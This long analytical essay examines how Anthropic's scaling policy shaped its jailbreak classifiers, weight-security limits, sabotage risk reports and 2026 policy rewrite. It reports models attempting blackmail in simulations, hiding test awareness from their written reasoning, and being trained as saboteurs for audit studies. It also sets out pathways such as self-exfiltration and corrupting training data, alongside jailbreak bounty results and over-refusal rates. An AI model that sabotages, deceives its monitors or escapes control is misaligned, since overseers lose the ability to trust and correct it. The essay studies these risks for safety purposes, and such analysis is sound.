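Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the filter's estimate of y after t tokens. B is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L₀ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum includes the penalty at every token, the filter does best if it recognises a harmful answer early.

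The written list makes the filters easy to change. To cover a new danger, staff edit the list and generate new examples. If somebody reports a jailbreak, a language model can write many variations on it for the next round of training. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming. Training on variations of the earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, although putting it into service could take days. Retraining also increased false alarms, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions.

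### The first tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Each tried to find a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours in total (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). An automatic grader compared each answer with what the same model would give without any safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When the grader required full detail, the most successful attacker got answers to six questions across all attempts.

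The researchers used that attacker to estimate how much the filters would hinder a real project. Suppose building a weapon takes N steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting the detailed answer each step needs. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. In the researchers' own calculation, which also counts partial answers, the filters could cut the help available for a long process by several orders of magnitude. They present this only as an illustration, and it probably overstates the filters' effect, since a real attacker who fails at one step can try again or look elsewhere.

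The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a cheaper, more selective version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests using jailbreaks not seen in training, 86% succeeded without classifiers and under 5% succeeded with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

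These results, which are often quoted together, describe different systems. The attackers spent thousands of hours on the prototype filter, which refused nearly half of all traffic. The researchers evaluated the practical filter only with automated tests. When they trained it to cover the prototype's full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Anthropic then invited the public to try to get a later version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. So universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one by then took a skilled person about a week of work.

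This was still not the system that protected Opus 4. Anthropic said its production classifiers were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat. Its evidence for the release version came mostly from automated tests, in which the filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised biology questions, and from a new bug bounty round. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* had described the system tested in that round as part of the effort to meet the ASL-3 standard. The attackers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

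### Later versions

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the first paper's design and tested three replacements. The first checks each answer together with its question, which makes disguised content easier to recognise. This takes a lot of compute, so the second uses a small classifier to check everything and a larger one to check only what the small one flags.

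The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. Because the model computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

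| System | Running cost (old system = 100) | Serious breaches | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, probe then filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

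The new system costs a small fraction of what the old one did to run, and it refuses about one request in 2,000. Companies therefore have much less commercial reason to weaken the filters.

The gain in protection is harder to judge because breaches are so rare. Attackers found one breach in 198,000 attempts, when the old system's rate would have produced between three and four. Even at the old rate, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in nine. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between tests. However, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours on the production version, whereas they had found four against the old system, after an average of 27 hours each.

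However, some attackers are stronger than paid volunteers. The volunteers also found no universal jailbreak for the version with two filters, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find one.

### Why the researchers built them

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of RSPs, worked on Anthropic's ASL-3 report and led the 2026 rewrite of the policy. His account credits the old policy with some success and also criticizes it, and these roles give him a reason to do each.

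He writes that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks, and that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP. Engineers then had to build the classifiers into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure that partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities and did not all agree about what was dangerous, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

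The published safeguards report had a similar effect. When someone proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged but did not rule out changes that would increase risk.

This is good evidence that a tripwire can change what a company works on. It also supports the defenders' view that tripwires lead companies to build protections the market would not, since Karnofsky calls the goal an odd one for a business and credits the RSP with making it a priority.

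Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" that this kind of jailbreak resistance deserved all the energy it got. He notes that help for beginners with chemical and biological weapons is not among the very largest risks, and asks whether moderate protection on many topics might have been better than strong protection on a few. He also concedes that the classifiers were not obviously a better use of the researchers' time than whatever else they would have done, though he leans towards thinking they were, because the project was fairly quick and produced something useful.

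Karnofsky says that the researchers would have done something else, but not that it would have been alignment research, which the critics need to show. The first classifier paper has more than forty authors, so many people were involved, but a list of authors does not show how long each of them spent on the work or what they put aside. His account therefore supports the claim that tripwires direct research, but leaves open whether they took effort away from alignment.

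### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who ran a stolen model would have the long, repeated access that the deployment safeguards are meant to prevent. This is why the ASL-3 security standard focuses on preventing theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Most followed good practice elsewhere, such as a rule that employees' computers run only approved software.

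The unusual measure was a limit on how fast data can leave the secure system, called an egress bandwidth control. Model weights are large, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. If a model took up a terabyte and only one megabyte a second could leave, for example, copying it out would take more than eleven days, even for an intruder who had defeated every other defence, and staff would have that long to notice. In May 2025 the limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to reach rates low enough to make theft very difficult only over time. It reported an immediate side benefit in that staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

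Karnofsky thinks the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security team faster, which he considers good. The company reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% the standard called for. He considers the limits on outgoing data a reasonable but debatable bet. But he worries that the focus on model weights led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack.

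Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it required less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower bar without limiting outgoing data. Version 2.2 of the policy supports the lower bar, since it excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The limits on outgoing data, the most distinctive security project of the period, may therefore not have been necessary for compliance, and staff's beliefs about the standard seem to have mattered as much as its wording.

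Holmström and Milgrom's model fits this episode well, but the neglected task is ordinary security, not the one critics of tripwires usually have in mind. Protecting the weights and improving ordinary security need many of the same engineers, so rewarding one can easily reduce work on the other.

### Do the classifiers stop a determined attacker?

A critic who commented on Karnofsky's post argued that the safeguards would barely slow someone making a biological weapon, because anyone can jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours of effort, a tiny part of the time the weapon would take. The critic allowed that Anthropic might have met its own standard, but thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would remain at most a moderate obstacle. The critic also said they had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

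Another commenter replied that the critic's main example involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind the example confirmed this. The team later got past the biological filters too, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours. They reported the vulnerability, and it has since been fixed.

The thread also covered the difference between bypassing the filters once and bypassing them repeatedly over months. If each question does take ten hours, three dozen would take 360 hours, or nine working weeks, and every failed attempt would give the monitoring system another chance to detect the misuse. Practice makes later questions easier, but perhaps not by much. In Anthropic's public challenge, people who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth.

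The answers may also be wrong, and a beginner has no good way to tell. Cunningham and colleagues found that Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one kind of attack and to 32% with another. They considered this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

Anthropic had considered an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret. Because Anthropic starts to fix a jailbreak once somebody reports it, the attacker would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and hobbyists who are also looking, which the company thought unlikely.

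Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that British and American government testers found several weaknesses in its classifiers, including a sophisticated universal jailbreak that led the company to rework its defences instead of only fixing that one flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from many companies, has broken every system it has tried. However, UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time AISI needs to find a universal jailbreak has risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

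Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful content took about ten minutes. More capable models were hardly any harder to break than less capable ones, and Davies attributes the gains in protection to engineering investment. The figures cover several companies, so they do not isolate the effect of Anthropic's policy. Still, jailbreaking took about thirty times longer on a subject that the main company frameworks single out, as one would expect if the frameworks were directing the work.

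Newer results favour the attackers. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Automation also makes the time a jailbreak takes a less informative measure of protection. Fifty hours of skilled human work is a real obstacle, but an attacker who can avoid a ban can easily leave a program running that long.

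Much of the disagreement depends on who the attacker is. AISI's testers are among the best in the world at finding jailbreaks, and a lone beginner in biology is unlikely to match them but could pay someone who can. The malicious user in Karnofsky's original example had $50,000, about twice Anthropic's highest bounty. Anthropic watches the black market for this reason and has said it will review the bounty if jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

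A determined attacker could also use a different model. Davies found that models with public weights were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. Filters on Claude therefore help only while Claude can do something dangerous that less protected models cannot. The benefit is larger if other companies copy the method. OpenAI runs a comparable system for biology, with a quick topic check followed by a more careful one.

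On this evidence, the classifiers are a serious obstacle for unskilled people, such as Karnofsky's beginner, and a modest one for skilled or well-funded teams. Before the classifiers, a beginner could have copied a working jailbreak from the internet. This improvement probably justifies a fairly quick research project. It is harder to say whether it justifies the continuing effort across the company, because nobody knows how many people would try to build such a weapon or how much a model would help them.

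That effort has grown since 2025. Anthropic now also runs classifiers against cyberattacks, although version 2.2 of its policy had no threshold for them. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" than before, so the classifiers block more harmless requests to catch more dangerous ones. They also block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has a better way to check who is asking.

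## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

The main counterexample to the critics' argument is the affirmative case required by Anthropic's 2025 policy. Once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, a threshold called AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to make a case that addressed "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals". Better jailbreak classifiers would do almost nothing to meet that requirement.

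No Claude model had reached the threshold by October 2025, but Anthropic wrote a trial version of the affirmative case for Claude Opus 4.

### A rehearsal

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the exercise "practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations". Its aims were to learn what would be difficult about making an affirmative case before the policy required one, and to find gaps in the company's existing protections. So the policy did lead to work on misalignment, and as with the classifiers, the work began before any model had triggered the condition.

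The policy had not required such an early start. It set a checkpoint before the threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic would aim to have its ASL-3 security more or less ready, share an update on its progress and begin testing for the full threshold. It made no commitments about misalignment at that checkpoint.

The researchers' interest in the subject also predated the report. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, said that staff had been working on such cases for more than two years and had drafted some for hypothetical future models. The work therefore began around the time of the first RSP, so it is hard to tell how much of it the policy caused. The policy may mostly have given a definite purpose to people who would have studied the subject in some form anyway.

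Anthropic (2025) published the roughly 60-page report on 28 October, after about six months of work. Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Opus 4 taking misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Opus 4 was below the threshold, so this conclusion had no consequences under the policy. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report's argument did not cover. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than Opus 4, and both newer models were better at noticing when they were being tested.

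### Why three arguments became dozens

The team had planned to make three separate arguments, each strong enough to stand alone. The capability argument would show that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, the alignment argument that it did not intend to, and the control argument that staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time. Three independent arguments are much safer than one. If each had a one in ten chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand.

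Bowman said that none of the three arguments held up well enough for current models. The capability argument fails for simple kinds of sabotage because, without monitoring, models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". The alignment argument almost works. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that something unusual in a single conversation would make a model behave abnormally when it could do damage. Researchers know what a good control argument would require, but no leading company had built all the necessary monitoring, and privacy and response times were still problems.

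The arguments were also probably not independent. Anthropic says in the report that the limits of Opus 4's abilities often matter indirectly, by giving staff confidence that a simple monitor or an alignment test will catch bad behaviour. If the model were much better at deception than staff believed, all three arguments would weaken at once, and the chance of all three being wrong would be closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand.

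So the team broke the argument into a few dozen small claims about what the model could do, how it behaved and who would notice if it misbehaved. They then combined these claims in different ways for different dangers.

### Nine pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic uses the word "sabotage" for misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and help bring about a later catastrophe. The term excludes misuse by people and also flattery, which is a form of misalignment but needs different tests. Anthropic listed nine representative pathways, each describing an early step, such as tampering with safety research, that could make a later catastrophe more likely. It revised the list until it was reasonably confident that ruling out these nine would rule out most of the risk.

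For each pathway, they judged how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. They then rated how much reassurance they got from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and from monitoring.

| Pathway | How often | How difficult | Reassurance from the model's goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
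| A few well-chosen acts of sabotage against safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and operating alone | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
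| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Three general claims do most of the work:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
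- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

If a pathway needs difficult actions, the claims about reliability and concealment make it unlikely. If it needs the model to misbehave repeatedly in unconnected conversations, the claim about goals makes it unlikely, because only a stable goal would produce that pattern. A leak needs only one easy action, so none of the claims makes one much less likely. Anthropic considered leaks the least well controlled of the nine pathways, but also the furthest from catastrophe.

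The evidence for these claims came almost entirely from the model's behaviour. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When its written reasoning was switched on, the model always mentioned the side task there, which made it easy to catch. An alignment audit used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. The model sometimes tried blackmail in extreme simulated situations, but it did so openly. The auditors found no sign of a consistent hidden goal.

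In the first full argument of this kind, Anthropic made no significant use of interpretability tools, although it expected them to give firmer assurance against a model that deliberately undermines its tests. The company had once expected interpretability research to supply its strongest evidence.

### METR's review and a correction

An internal team whose job is to challenge the company's alignment work had access to the same information and wrote a critique, which disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR did the same from outside. Bowman described METR as having no financial relationship with Anthropic, though it had helped to invent RSPs. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and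 the final version listed three significant and nine minor problems.

METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Much of Anthropic's case assumed that a model planning something harmful would reveal the plan in its written reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test, or hide a bad goal, without writing down any reasoning about it. Training could even teach the model to do this if it penalised revealing bad intentions.

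METR therefore asked how much of that pressure there had been. Anthropic first replied that it was negligible, but when METR asked for details, staff investigated and found that it might not have been negligible. They revised parts of the report, and Anthropic says the exchange sped up changes to its training, which it had altered for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to make their written reasoning more trustworthy. This improvement in how the company trains its models came about because Anthropic had to convince someone outside the company.

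METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees to see whether their accounts matched the company's written answers, but managed to speak to only one. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

METR also doubted Anthropic's evidence that its audits work. Auditors had caught models that researchers had trained to misbehave, but METR pointed out that the misbehaviour was so common and easy to trigger that catching it was unsurprising. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran a test closer to the risk of real sabotage. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, who also acts as an auditor in the company's real audits, had two hours to tell them apart with the help of an automated auditor,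 and he identified all five correctly.

The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall results. It had found clear evidence against the other two, including open statements of intent, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. A human found it by reading the worst conversations. The researchers had not trained any of the saboteurs to hide from an audit, so METR's main worry about subtle misalignment remains untested.

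### What the work changed

Bowman recommends such exercises to other developers, if only because they produce good plans for future work. In writing the argument, the company learned that an interpretability method it "hadn't been prioritizing" could greatly strengthen part of the case, and that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways. Bowman did not name the method or say how many people started work on it. Still, this is the clearest example from Anthropic of a rule about misalignment making alignment research look more valuable to the company.

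An appendix to the report lists ten projects that would strengthen the case for Opus 4 and similar models. Five would improve monitoring, review or record-keeping inside the company, such as automatic checks on most internal use of Claude. Four would improve the company's tests, for instance by making them look more like real work. Only one would make the model better behaved, by training it in more situations that tend to bring out misaligned behaviour and penalising that behaviour when it appears.

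Anthropic thought this extra training would help because Opus 4's behaviour was still improving quickly when training ended. But it estimated that monitoring most internal use could reduce the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could also stop the model. A manager with this list and a deadline would sensibly start with the monitor. OpenAI's framework creates a similar temptation by letting the company choose among five claims about a misaligned model. Anthropic's list does favour quick projects, because the company was looking for things it could do soon, so research that might take years was unlikely to appear on it.

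### The reports of 2026

Anthropic dropped the affirmative case when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but it had already promised reports of this kind for every future model that advances the frontier. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that month and used the same structure for the sabotage chapter of its broader *Risk Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every three to six months.

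Anthropic still concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but the evidence had changed. Anthropic now included some exploratory interpretability work and made a separate argument that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The report covered eight pathways because it no longer included leaks, which the company had found hardest to rule out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

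Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company had released only to selected customers. Anthropic reduced the argument to how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. It no longer treated the model's weakness as a separate part of the argument. In 2025, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 made clear errors after tens of minutes of independent work, but Mythos Preview was highly capable at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days.

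To replace some of that lost reassurance, Anthropic looked for the causes of misalignment in training. Staff checked training tasks for flaws that might reward a model for cheating or seeking power, and monitored the model's behaviour as it trained. They fixed many flaws but missed some. Anthropic also says these checks cannot find every kind of misalignment. They would miss deceptive alignment, for example, because the model's behaviour in training would look harmless.

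Interpretability also produced evidence on METR's disagreement from the year before, when METR had warned that a model might suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Mythos Preview had done this in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing. Anthropic could not have found it by reading what the model wrote. The Mythos work is a better argument for interpretability than anything in the pilot report, where Anthropic did not use it.

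Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk rose because the model was more capable and staff let it work more independently, which increased the danger from any remaining misalignment by more than the better alignment reduced it. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable ones.

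Anthropic wrote in the document that there was an achievable path to significant improvement. Three days after publication, it corrected the document to clarify that it meant risks from the kinds of misalignment it had already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. This distinction is close to the one between applied and fundamental alignment research.

Some of the most useful evidence came from monitoring Mythos Preview in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards. A day was too short to test the long tasks that worried the company most.

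In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of the alignment risk from its next model, Claude Mythos 5, from "low" to "very low". By August, the company had raised its general estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic has described four incidents in which a model was taking a test built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test had been misconfigured and the model was connected to the open internet. Staff then searched a large archive of transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

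The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports until reading the 186-page August one (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures "rather alarming" but would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. Such disclosure is a good reason to want these reports, whatever their effect on alignment research.

### Evidence about today's models

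The affirmative case shows that tripwires can reward alignment work as well as safeguards and security, so the critics' argument is too strong if it rules this out. Anthropic's condition gave alignment researchers a reason to test their audits, helped change how the company trains its models, and made at least one interpretability method look more useful. But almost all of this is applied alignment work, as one would expect from a condition about "the most immediate" risks.

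Writing the case also took up researchers' time. Bowman said that most of the last several months had been spent gathering information about who would see a strange action by the model, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. Anthropic needed this information, but a good investigator could have gathered much of it without any background in alignment, and some of Anthropic's alignment researchers helped write the case. Even a condition about misalignment can therefore take effort away from fundamental research, though nobody has said what these researchers would otherwise have done.

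The requirement could become a stronger incentive for alignment research as models improve. The pilot report was possible largely because Opus 4 was not good enough at deception to fool its auditors, and Anthropic warned in the report that models in the near future might be able to subvert many of the same tests. Once a model can do that, more tests of the same kind will not produce a convincing case. To make an honest affirmative case, the company would then need fundamental alignment research that provides better interpretability or some other way of knowing what a model will do when nobody can check it.

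That would reward alignment research only if failing to make the case had consequences for the company. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were not claiming to have met a preset level of safety. The pilot report could not have stopped a release under the policy. When the risk estimate rose in August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its most powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. That may well be reasonable at a risk the company still calls low. But Anthropic has not said how high an estimate would make it stop. Until it does, a manager deciding what to fund can treat a worse estimate as something to publish and explain.

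## Anthropic's 2026 policy revision and its published safety goals

Although Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required, they could see how to meet it but not the standards above it. In February 2026, before any model had triggered those higher standards, the company rewrote its policy around goals it thought it could reach.

### The standards above ASL-3

Anthropic never wrote detailed standards for ASL-4 and beyond. It says it deliberately left them "largely undefined" in 2023, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do. By 2025 it had set the capability thresholds that would trigger them. A model would cross the upper weapons threshold, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the upper research threshold, AI R&D-5, if it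 could dramatically speed up AI progress.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that people generally took the missing standards to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers, and perhaps make its models resist jailbreaks by the same attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without either pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be much the same, for example by offering models only in very limited settings.

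Anthropic supports this view with a RAND report that grades the security of model weights and calls its top level, SL5, "currently not possible". A company at SL5 could stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking agencies. ASL-4 would probably have required less. GovAI matches ASL-4 security to SL4, the level below, so RAND's finding about SL5 does not establish whether Anthropic could have met ASL-4. Karnofsky's estimate is more relevant, and some of Anthropic's critics agree with it. One had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the ASL-4 security commitments were unachievable. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic could not serve most of its customers without keeping its weights in many internet-connected data centres.

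Karnofsky also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would have been a mistake. Some competitors would have treated it as an opportunity, and governments would have been hard to persuade while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. A company that stopped then would seem to be raising a false alarm. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause, but does not think anyone can specify them reliably in advance.

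The higher standards affected the company well before any model triggered them. Karnofsky writes that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared because the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that slow progress or new regulation would keep them from being held to the standards. The hypothetical lab with 100 units of effort and a condition that required 300 was in much the same position.

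The standards also put pressure on risk assessment. If staff had declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that protections were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

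These judgements were becoming harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold, but said that ruling this out now depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about misalignment, not to pause. Anthropic published a sabotage report on the model anyway, so it does not seem to have been avoiding the work. But whether the company had to pause would have depended on similar judgements. A tripwire is a weak incentive for any kind of safety work if the people who would bear the consequences of crossing it also decide whether a model has crossed it.

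### Which targets work

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning likely to remain a good use of effort compared with the alternatives. He compares this to running five kilometres, where a runner trying to set a personal record will go faster than one trying to set a world record. Jailbreak resistance was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. ASL-3 security was achievable but undemanding on one interpretation, and ambitious but unrealistic on another. The goals for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were not close to achievable.

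Karnofsky and others had based the old requirements on what protections would make the risk low, not on what a company could build in time. He had assumed that companies would object to anything impossible. He thought that if companies had powerful AI soon and there was no regulation, they would eventually "figure something out". He had not expected people to treat the policy as a promise that would be very difficult to revise.

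He also describes how a badly chosen requirement can do harm. People who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. Employees who care about safety often do much of the compliance work, so the rule can take them away from what should be their top priorities, a concern close to the critics' argument.

However, Karnofsky's criteria do not favour fundamental alignment research. He writes that much of the work on controlling very powerful AI is exploratory, that it is very hard to say whether it will succeed, and that some of the main risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced. Nobody can promise results under those conditions, so a company that publishes only achievable targets will tend to choose safeguards, security and applied alignment work, even if its leaders think the fundamental problem is more important.

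### What version 3.0 changed

In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate protections were in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that wording. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

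| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, for people with basic training | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significant help with new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, for expert-backed teams | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security close to SL4 |
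| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and on the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automation of the work of large, top-tier research teams | Finish ambitious security projects; monitor AI development closely; assess alignment systematically; get outside review of its risk assessment | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

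The most demanding requirement about misalignment is in the right-hand column of the last row. A developer should argue that training has not given its models dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The argument should also account for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. Making it convincingly would probably require fundamental alignment research. Anthropic says it will work towards these recommendations but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

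Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model this capable, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all the competitors at that level can make such arguments and it cannot match them. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' unreleased models, which may not be much.

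The new policy requires regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to avoid weakening a goal simply because it could not achieve it.

Anthropic no longer threatens to hold back a model if it misses one of these goals. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide enough pressure, since he thinks the old policy motivated people mainly through public goals that the leadership supported. He admits that the new incentive may be weaker than the prospect that "the company may have to stop training new models", and says he cannot be confident that the Roadmap will work.

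Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps both the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. It was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

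### Did Anthropic break a promise?

GovAI's commentary describes a rather negative first reaction, mainly out of concern that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Its view became more positive after a closer look, because it was already doubtful that the company would pause and the old policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the policy's second version, Anthropic could relax its protections if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

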